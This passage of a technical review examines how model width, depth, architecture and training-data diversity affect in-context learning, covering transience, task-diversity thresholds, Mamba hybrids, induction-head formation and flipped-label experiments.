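Depth had no consistent effect. In-context learning faded at a similar rate at every depth tested, and its peak was lower in an 18-layer model than in a 12-layer one. Width had a clearer effect. Contrary to expectation, wider models reached a higher peak and lost in-context learning more slowly.

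To find out why, they trained models on data that only one strategy could solve. Wider models consistently did better on data that required memorising, but extra width did not reliably help on data that required in-context learning. Even so, when the data allowed either strategy, in-context learning lasted longer in wider models.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the two strategies compete for space in the vector that each layer passes to the next, and that a wider vector has room for both. This differs from the race that Nguyen and Reddy describe, because their model adds the two scores and neither mechanism takes up space that the other needs. A theory based only on learning speed would not explain the benefit of width.

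The result comes from two runs per setting, and the experimenters did not vary width and class count together. It suggests that a wider model could keep learning in context with fewer classes, but it doesn't measure how many fewer.

A further experiment applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. In-context learning still faded when only the attention layers had weight decay, but it lasted longer when the MLPs or the image encoder did, where the network probably stores its memorised labels. This agrees with Nguyen and Reddy's theory, in which in-context learning fades if the attention layer has a stronger weight penalty than the MLP, and persists if the attention layer has no penalty.

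Depth did affect transience in He and colleagues' modular-arithmetic models, but that task differs from Omniglot in many ways, so there may be no single rule for how depth affects transience.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and transience by a single trade-off. They trained transformers on three kinds of task:

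- In the first, the network saw balls drawn from one of M urns and had to predict the colour of the next ball.
- The second was linear regression.
- The third was classification with labelled items, in a design adapted from Nguyen and Reddy.

Each of the three settings has two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the prompt comes from one of the M training tasks, as dMMSE does. The generalising predictor assumes that it comes from the wider distribution those tasks were drawn from, as ridge regression does. In all three settings, the transformers mostly behaved like one predictor or the other, and training on more tasks made them generalise more. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalised early in training and memorised later.

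Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as weighing evidence for the two predictors. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, and this advantage counts for more as training continues. But it is more complex, because it has to represent every training task, so the simpler predictor dominates early in training. They model the network's output as an average of the two predictions, weighted by the current evidence for each. With three fitted parameters and no access to the network's weights, this model predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly, including in conditions not used for fitting.

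The model also predicts that doubling the number of tasks should more than double how long in-context learning lasts before memorising takes over. The experiments showed the same trend of faster-than-proportional growth.

On this account, a larger network may need more training tasks because it can represent a complex solution more easily. That would fit the small regression model of Raventós and colleagues, whose task threshold rose when the model was made larger. It doesn't explain why in-context learning faded more slowly in wider networks in the Omniglot experiments, unless width also changes how the two solutions interact.

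*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) shows this transition inside a transformer trained to predict sequences in which each state depends on the previous one. While the network inferred each sequence's rules from the context, the researchers found no neurons that represented the transition rules of particular training tasks. They found such neurons after the network switched to retrieving stored rules. Retrieval, the more complex solution, had slowly taken over because it fitted the training data better.

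### Two solvable models from 2026

These accounts rely on fitted or separately measured quantities. Two papers from late 2026 instead derive the effect of task diversity mathematically, in models simple enough to solve. The two papers define size very differently.

The size that matters in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) is that of the process generating the data, which has M topics and a vocabulary of V words. Each topic has its own probability for every word, and each document consists of words drawn at random from one topic. This is the urn task of Wurgaft and colleagues with words in place of balls.

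The best rule for a new topic only counts words. After t words, of which c were the word in question, the probability that this word comes next is

$$\frac{c+1}{t+V}$$

With a vocabulary of 32 words, a word that has appeared 7 times in 96 words gets a probability of 8/128, or 1/16. A specialised predictor does better on the training topics because it has already stored their word probabilities and only has to identify the current topic.

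To specialise, a network has to estimate about MV probabilities from the training data. With n training words in total, Cagnetta and Christensen prove that even the best possible learner has an average excess loss of about

$$\frac{M(V-1)}{2n}$$

so it needs many more than MV words. The counting rule is much simpler. A learner that has to discover it from the data estimates about V² numbers, however many topics there are. It becomes worthwhile once

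$$n \gtrsim \frac{V^2}{2G}$$

where G is the average reduction in loss from using the rule instead of guessing uniformly. If M is much larger than V/(2G), in-context learning therefore comes first and specialisation follows.

One example has 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, which makes G about 0.23. By these formulas, in-context learning begins to help after roughly 17 documents, and specialisation begins at around 128. With ten times as many topics, specialisation would begin at around 1,280 documents, but in-context learning would still begin to help at 17.

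Single-block transformers closely matched both predictions, which had no fitted parameters. Their loss on training topics depended on the number of training words divided by MV, and their in-context learning faded at the predicted point. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that in-context learning will inevitably fade as the training data grow, unless a limit on the network's parameters or training prevents it from specialising.

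They didn't test what happens when the network is too small. For each amount of data, they chose the width with the lowest loss on the training topics, from networks with about 50,000 to 3 million parameters. The best width increased with the number of topics. This suggests that a network of fixed width would eventually struggle to store all the topics and would keep using the counting rule, as in the first of Nguyen and Reddy's two cases.

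The theory also helps to interpret the regression threshold. Raventós and colleagues trained their base model on about two billion examples. With 2¹⁵ tasks of eight numbers each, that is nearly 8,000 examples for every number it would have to memorise. If regression is at all similar statistically to the topic model, the base model had more than enough data to specialise, so the reason it learned ridge regression instead must lie in the network or the way it trains.

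Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, study a smaller network, a single linear attention layer that learns regression. With d-dimensional inputs, it has d(d + 1) trainable parameters, or 110 when d is 10. Each training prompt has its own task, so M is the number of both prompts and tasks.

The network's output is linear in its parameters, so the training process can be solved exactly. With d = 10 and only 10 tasks, the training error fell almost to zero while the error on new tasks rose. With 100 tasks, both errors fell. The reason is clearest in a version with d² parameters and no weight decay, where each prompt constrains the parameters in one direction, so fewer than d² prompts leave some directions free. This version generalised only with more than about d² tasks.

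A network with larger d therefore needed more tasks to reach the same error on new ones. But d also sets the dimension of the regression problem, so the larger network faces a harder task. Raventós and colleagues varied the dimension without changing the model's size. Their thresholds were roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, so they grew in proportion to d, not d². Since a harder task alone can raise the threshold, we can't tell from Bai and Huang's result how much of the increase comes from the extra parameters.

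Memorising also means something different in Bai and Huang's model. They train on a fixed set of prompts, and their network fits those particular prompts, whereas Raventós and colleagues drew new examples for every sequence, so their transformer could memorise only the tasks.

### The effect on the diversity needed

| Study | Task | What increased | Diversity needed for in-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
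| Raventós and colleagues | Linear regression | Width or depth of the small model | More |
| | | Width of the base model | No change |
| | | Weight decay | Less, but with less accurate predictions |
| Kirsch and colleagues | Transformed digits | Transformer size | At least 8,192 tasks, and only if the model is large enough |
| He and colleagues | Modular arithmetic | Depth | Less from 2 to 4 blocks, more from 4 to 6 |
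| Singh and colleagues | Omniglot, bursty sequences | Width | Possibly less, since in-context learning lasted longer with the same classes |
| | | Depth | No consistent effect |
| Nguyen and Reddy | Items with fixed labels | Context length, at a fixed model size | More |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Urns, regression and classification | Training time | More |
| Cagnetta and Christensen | Documents from random topics | Amount of training data | More |
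| Bai and Huang | Linear regression | Input dimension, which also sets the number of parameters | More |

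## Language models trained on text

In the experiments on regression, characters and arithmetic, researchers could vary the number of tasks because they generated the tasks themselves. Nobody can count the tasks in ordinary text, so most studies of language models hold the text fixed and change the network. The few that change the text rarely compare networks at the same time. Experiments with artificial text fall between those with generated tasks and those with ordinary text.

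### Text from hidden Markov models

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) generated 1,000 documents, with about 10 million tokens in total, using hidden Markov models, which emit a token from each hidden state they pass through. Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities, such as Einstein, with one of ten properties, such as nationality, and a fixed table gives the token for each pair. Every document follows one of five "concepts", each a set of probabilities for moving from one property to the next.

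A test prompt strings together up to 64 short examples from one concept, and the network must supply the last token of one more. The ideal prediction is an average over the concepts θ:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

Each example shifts weight towards the right concept. If each example is half as likely under a wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples reduce the wrong concept's relative weight about a thousandfold.

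Prompts differ from the training documents because the transitions between examples are unnatural. Xie and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, the ideal predictor still picks the right answer if the evidence each example provides about the concept outweighs the distortion from these transitions. Longer examples provide more evidence, and in the experiments, the accuracy of both transformers and LSTMs rose with the number and length of the examples.

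These are the accuracies with 64 examples of ten tokens each, averaged over five training runs:

| Model | Parameters | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
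| LSTM, 6 layers | 28 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

With the smallest vocabulary, the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers had the same validation loss, 1.33, but the larger one was more accurate in context. Xie and colleagues suggest that size can therefore help in-context learning beyond its effect on the loss. The evidence is thin, because the 95% intervals of the two accuracies overlap and the difference disappears with a vocabulary of 150 tokens.

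The LSTM shows this more clearly. Its validation loss was slightly worse than the 16-layer transformer's (1.35), but its accuracy was 11 points higher. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) proposes defining emergent abilities by pretraining loss instead of model size: an ability is emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss lack it. That definition may work within one family of models, but on this text two architectures with nearly equal loss differed widely in accuracy.

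Vocabulary size is the only data property that varied for every network. A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because fewer hidden states share a token, so each token reveals more about the state. Going from 50 to 150 tokens raised the 4-layer transformer's accuracy by 33 points and the LSTM's by 3, though the LSTM had little room to improve.

### Why LSTMs succeed on this text

In 2024 Park and colleagues again found that an LSTM did best on hidden Markov text. The task suits a fixed-size state. To predict the next token, a network needs only the probability b of each pairing of a concept with a hidden state, and it can update these probabilities one token at a time:

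$$b_t(\theta, h') \propto e(o_t \mid h') \sum_h b_{t-1}(\theta, h)\, T_\theta(h, h')$$

Here T is the probability of moving from state h to state h′ under concept θ, and e is 1 if h′ produces the observed token and 0 otherwise. With five concepts and 100 hidden states, there are 500 numbers to track, and the LSTM has 4,608 memory-cell values. Once the network has updated the 500 numbers, it can discard the token. Unlike on Omniglot, it never has to find an earlier item by its content. Xie and colleagues likewise suggest that the LSTM may have done well because it resembles a hidden Markov model.

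When a model trains on bursty images with fixed labels, memorising the labels competes with using the context. In the hidden Markov text, however, the next token depends on a concept that the model can infer only from the context, so using the context lowers the loss throughout training.

In further tests, the 4-layer transformer did not improve with extra examples in the prompt after training on a single concept. Training on random transitions also failed to produce in-context learning, even though the network saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. The normally trained network failed on prompts from five new concepts. It had learned to identify which stored concept a prompt follows, which corresponds to the middle phase that Kirsch and colleagues found with digits. An Omniglot network has to do more because the test characters are new. The success of LSTMs on hidden Markov text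 therefore doesn't conflict with their failure on bursty images.

### Billions of parameters on the same text

Lee and colleagues trained models of 33 million parameters on the same TinyStories text. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) also compared models trained on the same text, but with about 8 billion parameters, in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They trained a transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 on 1.1 trillion tokens (70% English, 15% other languages and 15% code), and then a transformer, Mamba-2 and a hybrid on 3.5 trillion tokens. The hybrid has 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 MLP layers and 4 attention layers. Within each comparison, all models had the same training settings.

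On five common tests of language understanding, the pure Mamba models matched or slightly beat the transformer. They fell behind on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%:

| Training tokens | Model | No examples | Five examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 trillion | Transformer | 38.32% | 46.28% | 7.96 |
| | Mamba | 28.63% | 28.00% | −0.63 |
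| | Mamba-2 | 28.94% | 29.19% | 0.25 |
| 3.5 trillion | Transformer | 45.69% | 50.07% | 4.38 |
| | Mamba-2 | 47.25% | 48.70% | 1.45 |
| | Hybrid | 51.46% | 53.60% | 2.14 |

The Mamba models had about as much of the relevant knowledge as the transformer. In another version of the test, the prompt contains only the question, and the experimenters compare the probabilities of the full answers. With 1.1 trillion training tokens and no examples, the transformer scored 37.3% on this version, Mamba 38.3% and Mamba-2 37.7%. The standard version also requires the model to connect the right answer with its letter, which the Mamba models had not learned to do.

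When training was extended from 1.1 trillion to 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2's deficit relative to the transformer with five examples shrank from 17 points to 1.4. Stopping at 1.1 trillion would have made Mamba-2 look unable to learn the task, when it was only learning slowly. The hybrid also started behind the transformer and caught up only at about 1.5 trillion tokens. The longer runs also used larger batches and higher learning rates, so the extra text may not explain the whole improvement.

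Results differed on a phone-number lookup task, in which the prompt lists names and numbers, shows two sample questions with answers, and asks for one person's number. The transformer was almost perfect up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training sequences. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, the Mamba models started to make mistakes at about 500 tokens. After 3.5 trillion, Mamba-2 still couldn't answer reliably beyond about 1,000. Its wrong answers often had several digits right, so its state had kept an imprecise copy of the list. Telling the model at the start which person to look for helped only partly. The hybrid answered perfectly up to 5,500 tokens.

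RULER, a set of 13 artificial tests on long inputs, shows how much depends on the number of similar items. TREC, in which the model classifies questions from labelled examples, is closer to few-shot learning. These are the results for the models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, before any extra training on long inputs:

| Test | Mamba-2 | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a planted fact, easiest version | 100% | 100% | 100% |
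| Finding one fact among similar ones, hardest version | 5.5% | 58% | 96% |
| Average of all 13 RULER tests | 52.1% | 77.6% | 82.0% |
| TREC | 54% | 68% | 68.5% |

This agrees with the small recall experiments. Four attention layers were enough to remove the deficit. In smaller models with 130 million parameters, the loss was lowest when about 8% of the layers were attention layers.

The hybrid did worse than the transformer, however, on questions that require combining several documents. After further training on sequences of 16,000 tokens, it scored 42.2%, against 48.6% for the transformer. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents interfere with the Mamba-2 layers, which have to process them before reaching the question.

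The study varied the amount of training text but not its statistics. It shows that different architectures learn different abilities from the same text, but not whether more repetitive text would help one architecture more than another.

### A small number of heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, looked for the source of the MMLU gap inside trained models. The models came from different developers and were trained differently, so the study neither manipulated the training data nor held them fixed.

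Researchers removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, until its MMLU score collapsed. A version with about half the parameters still scored 66% but did badly on tests of knowledge. Switching off either of two attention heads in its last two layers cut the MMLU score to about 25%, the level of guessing, but left the knowledge scores unchanged.

A "gather" head collects the text of each answer option at the line break that ends it. An "aggregate" head in a later layer attends from the end of the prompt to the line break of the correct option and passes on that option's letter. This division of the task between two heads resembles that of an induction head.

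Bick and colleagues found the same two steps in two Mamba-based models. A Mamba layer's output can be written as a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so its weights can be compared with attention weights. The Mamba weights were less sharp than the transformer's and spread to neighbouring tokens, so the Mamba models needed more heads to carry out these steps. The reduced Llama needed one aggregate head to reach 98% of its full MMLU score, a reduced Mamba-2 model needed two to reach 95%, and a reduced Mamba model needed four to reach 86%.

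To test whether these heads cause the gap, they trained Mamba-2 layers one by one to imitate Llama's layers. The assembled model scored 64% on knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. They then put the original attention layers back, one at a time. Most swaps had little effect or made the model worse, but restoring layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 50%. Restoring just one head from that layer raised the score to 44%, and restoring two raised it to 50%.

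Two heads closed half of the gap. Bick and colleagues conclude that the retrieval gap lies in a few heads rather than the whole model. This goes somewhat further than the result supports, since 17 points of the gap remained. The imitation layers had never trained together, though, so the remaining gap may partly come from how the experimenters built the model.

Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer, learned to do the lookup in its attention layers, although training could have produced it in either kind. Disabling the lookup in nine attention heads reduced the model's MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its knowledge score stayed at about 70%. The intact Mamba-2 layers could not make up for the loss.

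These findings conflict with work on small models. Arora and colleagues had found that Mamba usually completes associative recall in one layer, whereas attention takes two steps. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to the shallow networks and artificial tasks in that study. It may also arise because an answer option spans several tokens, which a model has to combine before it can look anything up. In either case, a large language model may not use the mechanism found in a two-layer model.

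### Hybrids in 2025 and 2026

Pure state-space models still trail hybrids at recalling distant information, according to *Priming* (2026). The paper also cites evidence that, for the same amount of computation, running attention and state-space layers in parallel works better than stacking them. Falcon-H1 runs them in parallel, while Qwen3.5 stacks them, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer.

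*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) introduces a way to separate the contributions of attention and recurrence within one trained model. After the model reads the context and before it reads the question, the experimenters keep either the attention layers' stored keys and values or the recurrent layers' state, and reset the other. The training data, weights and prompt stay the same and only the form of memory changes, which comparisons between separately trained models can't achieve.

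*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a hybrid model with a recent transformer, Olmo 3, under nearly matched conditions. Its developers used Gated DeltaNet and removed two heads per layer so that the 7-billion-parameter hybrid had about the same size and training speed as the transformer. The transformer's gradients jumped in size more and more often during training, while the hybrid stayed stable. In small recall experiments, by contrast, the recurrent models were more fragile. However, the hybrid trained on an improved mixture of text that Olmo 3 had used only for its 32-billion-parameter version. Differences between the finished 7-billion-parameter models could therefore come from the text as well as the architecture, although early trial runs on the original mixture showed similar trends.

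### Simpler text for smaller models

If small models lack an ability because ordinary text is too complex for them, they might gain it by training on simpler text. Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models* by varying both the text and the model's size. They filtered a standard training corpus, keeping only passages made up almost entirely of about 21,000 words taken from transcripts of speech to children. This left 22 billion tokens, half of them from books. The models used the Llama architecture and had between 1 million and 165 million parameters. They trained the two largest on the full 22 billion tokens and the others on 2.1 billion.

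The tests were eight standard benchmarks, which cover grammar, common sense, paraphrase and similar skills. In a filtered version, the experimenters kept only items that use the simple vocabulary. Average accuracy without examples was as follows, where guessing gives 45%:

| Model | Training text | Full tests | Filtered tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 165 million | Filtered | 56% | 64% |
| Simple, 100 million | Filtered | 56% | 59% |
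| Pythia, 160 million | Ordinary | 57% | 54% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | Ordinary | 61% | 62% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | Ordinary | 66% | 67% |

On simple language, the 165-million-parameter model did slightly better than a Pythia model six times its size. The lead comes entirely from two of the eight tests, COPA and RTE. On the other six, the Pythia model averages 63% and the smaller model 58%. Pythia and OPT were also trained on different corpora and on far more text, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of simplification.

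In a better-controlled comparison, smaller models were trained with identical settings on 2.1 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text again did better on the tests, which supports the claim that simpler data help small models.

Muckatira and colleagues use "in-context learning" to mean solving a task from its description alone, without examples, so the ability their models gained differs from in-context learning as defined in the other experiments. Adding four examples to the prompt lowered the 165-million-parameter model's score from 62% to 54%, while the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model barely changed, from 59% to 60%. The researchers conclude that learning from examples probably requires larger models even when the language is simple. Simplifying the vocabulary also doesn't make text burstier or add tasks, so the experiment left out the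 properties that mattered most in the small-scale work.

### When induction heads form

Induction heads allow a more direct comparison with the small experiments, because researchers can measure them in any transformer. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads form early in training in models of every size with at least two layers. The heads formed within a narrow range, about 1 to 3 billion tokens according to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, a later paper that tested what determines the timing. Its experiments used models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, trained on web text with different batch and context sizes, and published Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters.

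Model size was the only factor with no significant effect. The number of training updates before induction heads appear was about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in each sequence. Multiplying U by BC gives the number of training tokens:

| Batch size | Context length | Updates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 16 million |
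| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

The correlation between predicted and measured onsets was 0.986. With a larger batch, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. The narrow range in Olsson and colleagues' models could therefore reflect similar training settings.

Longer contexts also made induction heads appear after fewer updates, although they delayed induction heads in the artificial recall tasks of Zucchet and colleagues. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* attributes the difference to three effects of a longer context: each update covers more tokens, natural text contains more repeated pairs, and the right match is harder to find. The first two effects dominate in ordinary text. Artificial tasks isolate the third, so their scaling with context length doesn't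 carry over to ordinary text.

The experimenters selected passages to vary the share that contained at least one repeated pair of tokens, while holding batch and context size constant. More repetition made the induction heads stronger but had no significant effect on when they appeared. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

They then trained 60 two-layer models on text generated from natural word-pair statistics, varying how often a token returns (frequency) and how often the same token follows it again (reliability). The strongest head reached half the maximum score along the line

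$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

At a frequency of 0.1, reliability has to be about 0.37, and at a frequency of 0.5 it has to be about 0.20. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Bursty Omniglot sequences are perfectly reliable because a class always keeps its label. This may be one reason repetition works so well there.

The last experiments used fully artificial text. Skewed word frequencies and groups of similar words mattered only near this boundary. With a frequency of 0.1 and reliability of 0.3, for example, induction heads formed only in text that had both a Zipf distribution and word groups. With much more repetition, neither was necessary. In Chan and colleagues' image data, skew had favoured memorising, so the effect of a Zipf distribution seems to depend on what else the data contain.

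The models trained on manipulated text were all the same size, and the experiments that varied size used ordinary text. We therefore know that size doesn't change when induction heads form on ordinary text, but not whether a larger model could form them from less repetitive text. The timing of induction heads may also be a poor guide to few-shot learning in large models, since work by Yin and Steinhardt attributes few-shot learning to a different set of heads.

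### Labels that contradict what the model knows

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in prompts to test whether trained language models follow the prompt or what they learned in training. Singh and colleagues used the same kind of test in their experiment with familiar characters. In a sentiment task, for example, Wei and colleagues labeled every positive review in the prompt "negative" and every negative review "positive". The prompts contained 16 examples per class. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the prompt should score below 50%.

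On average across six binary classification tasks, small models hardly changed their answers when the labels in the prompt were flipped. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. If each answer came either from the prompt or from stored knowledge, this model followed the flipped labels about 84% of the time. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell to chance but not clearly below it.

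OpenAI had not published the sizes of its later models, so Google's PaLM is the better test of size. Its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data. Larger versions followed the flipped labels more, and the lowest score was 31%. The experimenters changed only the prompts, not the training text.

A small model could fail this test because it relies on its stored knowledge or because it can't learn the new labels. Wei and colleagues separated the two explanations by replacing the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", which leaves no stored answer to rely on. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters stayed near chance and only the largest did well. Small models therefore fail with flipped labels at least partly because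 they are less able to learn new labels.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made models better at learning labels from the prompt but less likely to let those labels override ordinary meanings. It improved the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model's accuracy with meaningless labels by 9.6 percentage points, almost to the level of the 62-billion-parameter model. Yet with flipped labels, none of the tuned models, even the largest, fell below chance accuracy. This is the clearest case in language models of training data changing ability and preference in opposite directions. The likely reason is that the tuning examples used natural labels, which reward both learning from the prompt and relying on prior knowledge, as fixed labels do in Omniglot.

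Later work confirmed the effect of size but not a sharp divide between models that can flip and models that can't:

- *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test with 16 examples on several model families, with and without chat training. Larger models again followed flipped labels more. The paper treats such labels as noise, so the same behaviour also makes large models easier to mislead.
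- *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) gave LLaMA and Falcon models the longest prompts it used for each task. They usually still did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones.
- *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that the meanings of label words hold small models in place, and cites work in which even hundreds of examples were not enough.
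- *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) did get a language model to flip its labels for financial news, but this took many more examples than getting it to adopt a persona.

Architecture has less effect here than on retrieval. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested transformers, a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters and a hybrid with 1.2 billion on tasks such as detecting hate speech. All of them learned flipped labels, and their learning curves had the same shape, though the attention models gained most from extra examples. The success of such small models does not necessarily contradict the 2023 results, because the two studies set different standards. A model's accuracy on flipped labels can rise with more examples even if it still gives the ordinary answer most of the time.

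In the regression experiments, enlarging a small transformer raised its task-diversity threshold, which made memorising more likely on the same data. Larger language models, however, rely more on the context than smaller ones do. Ordinary text may be varied enough to exceed any such threshold, even for the largest PaLM model. To test this, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on texts of differing variety and then flip the example labels in the prompts.
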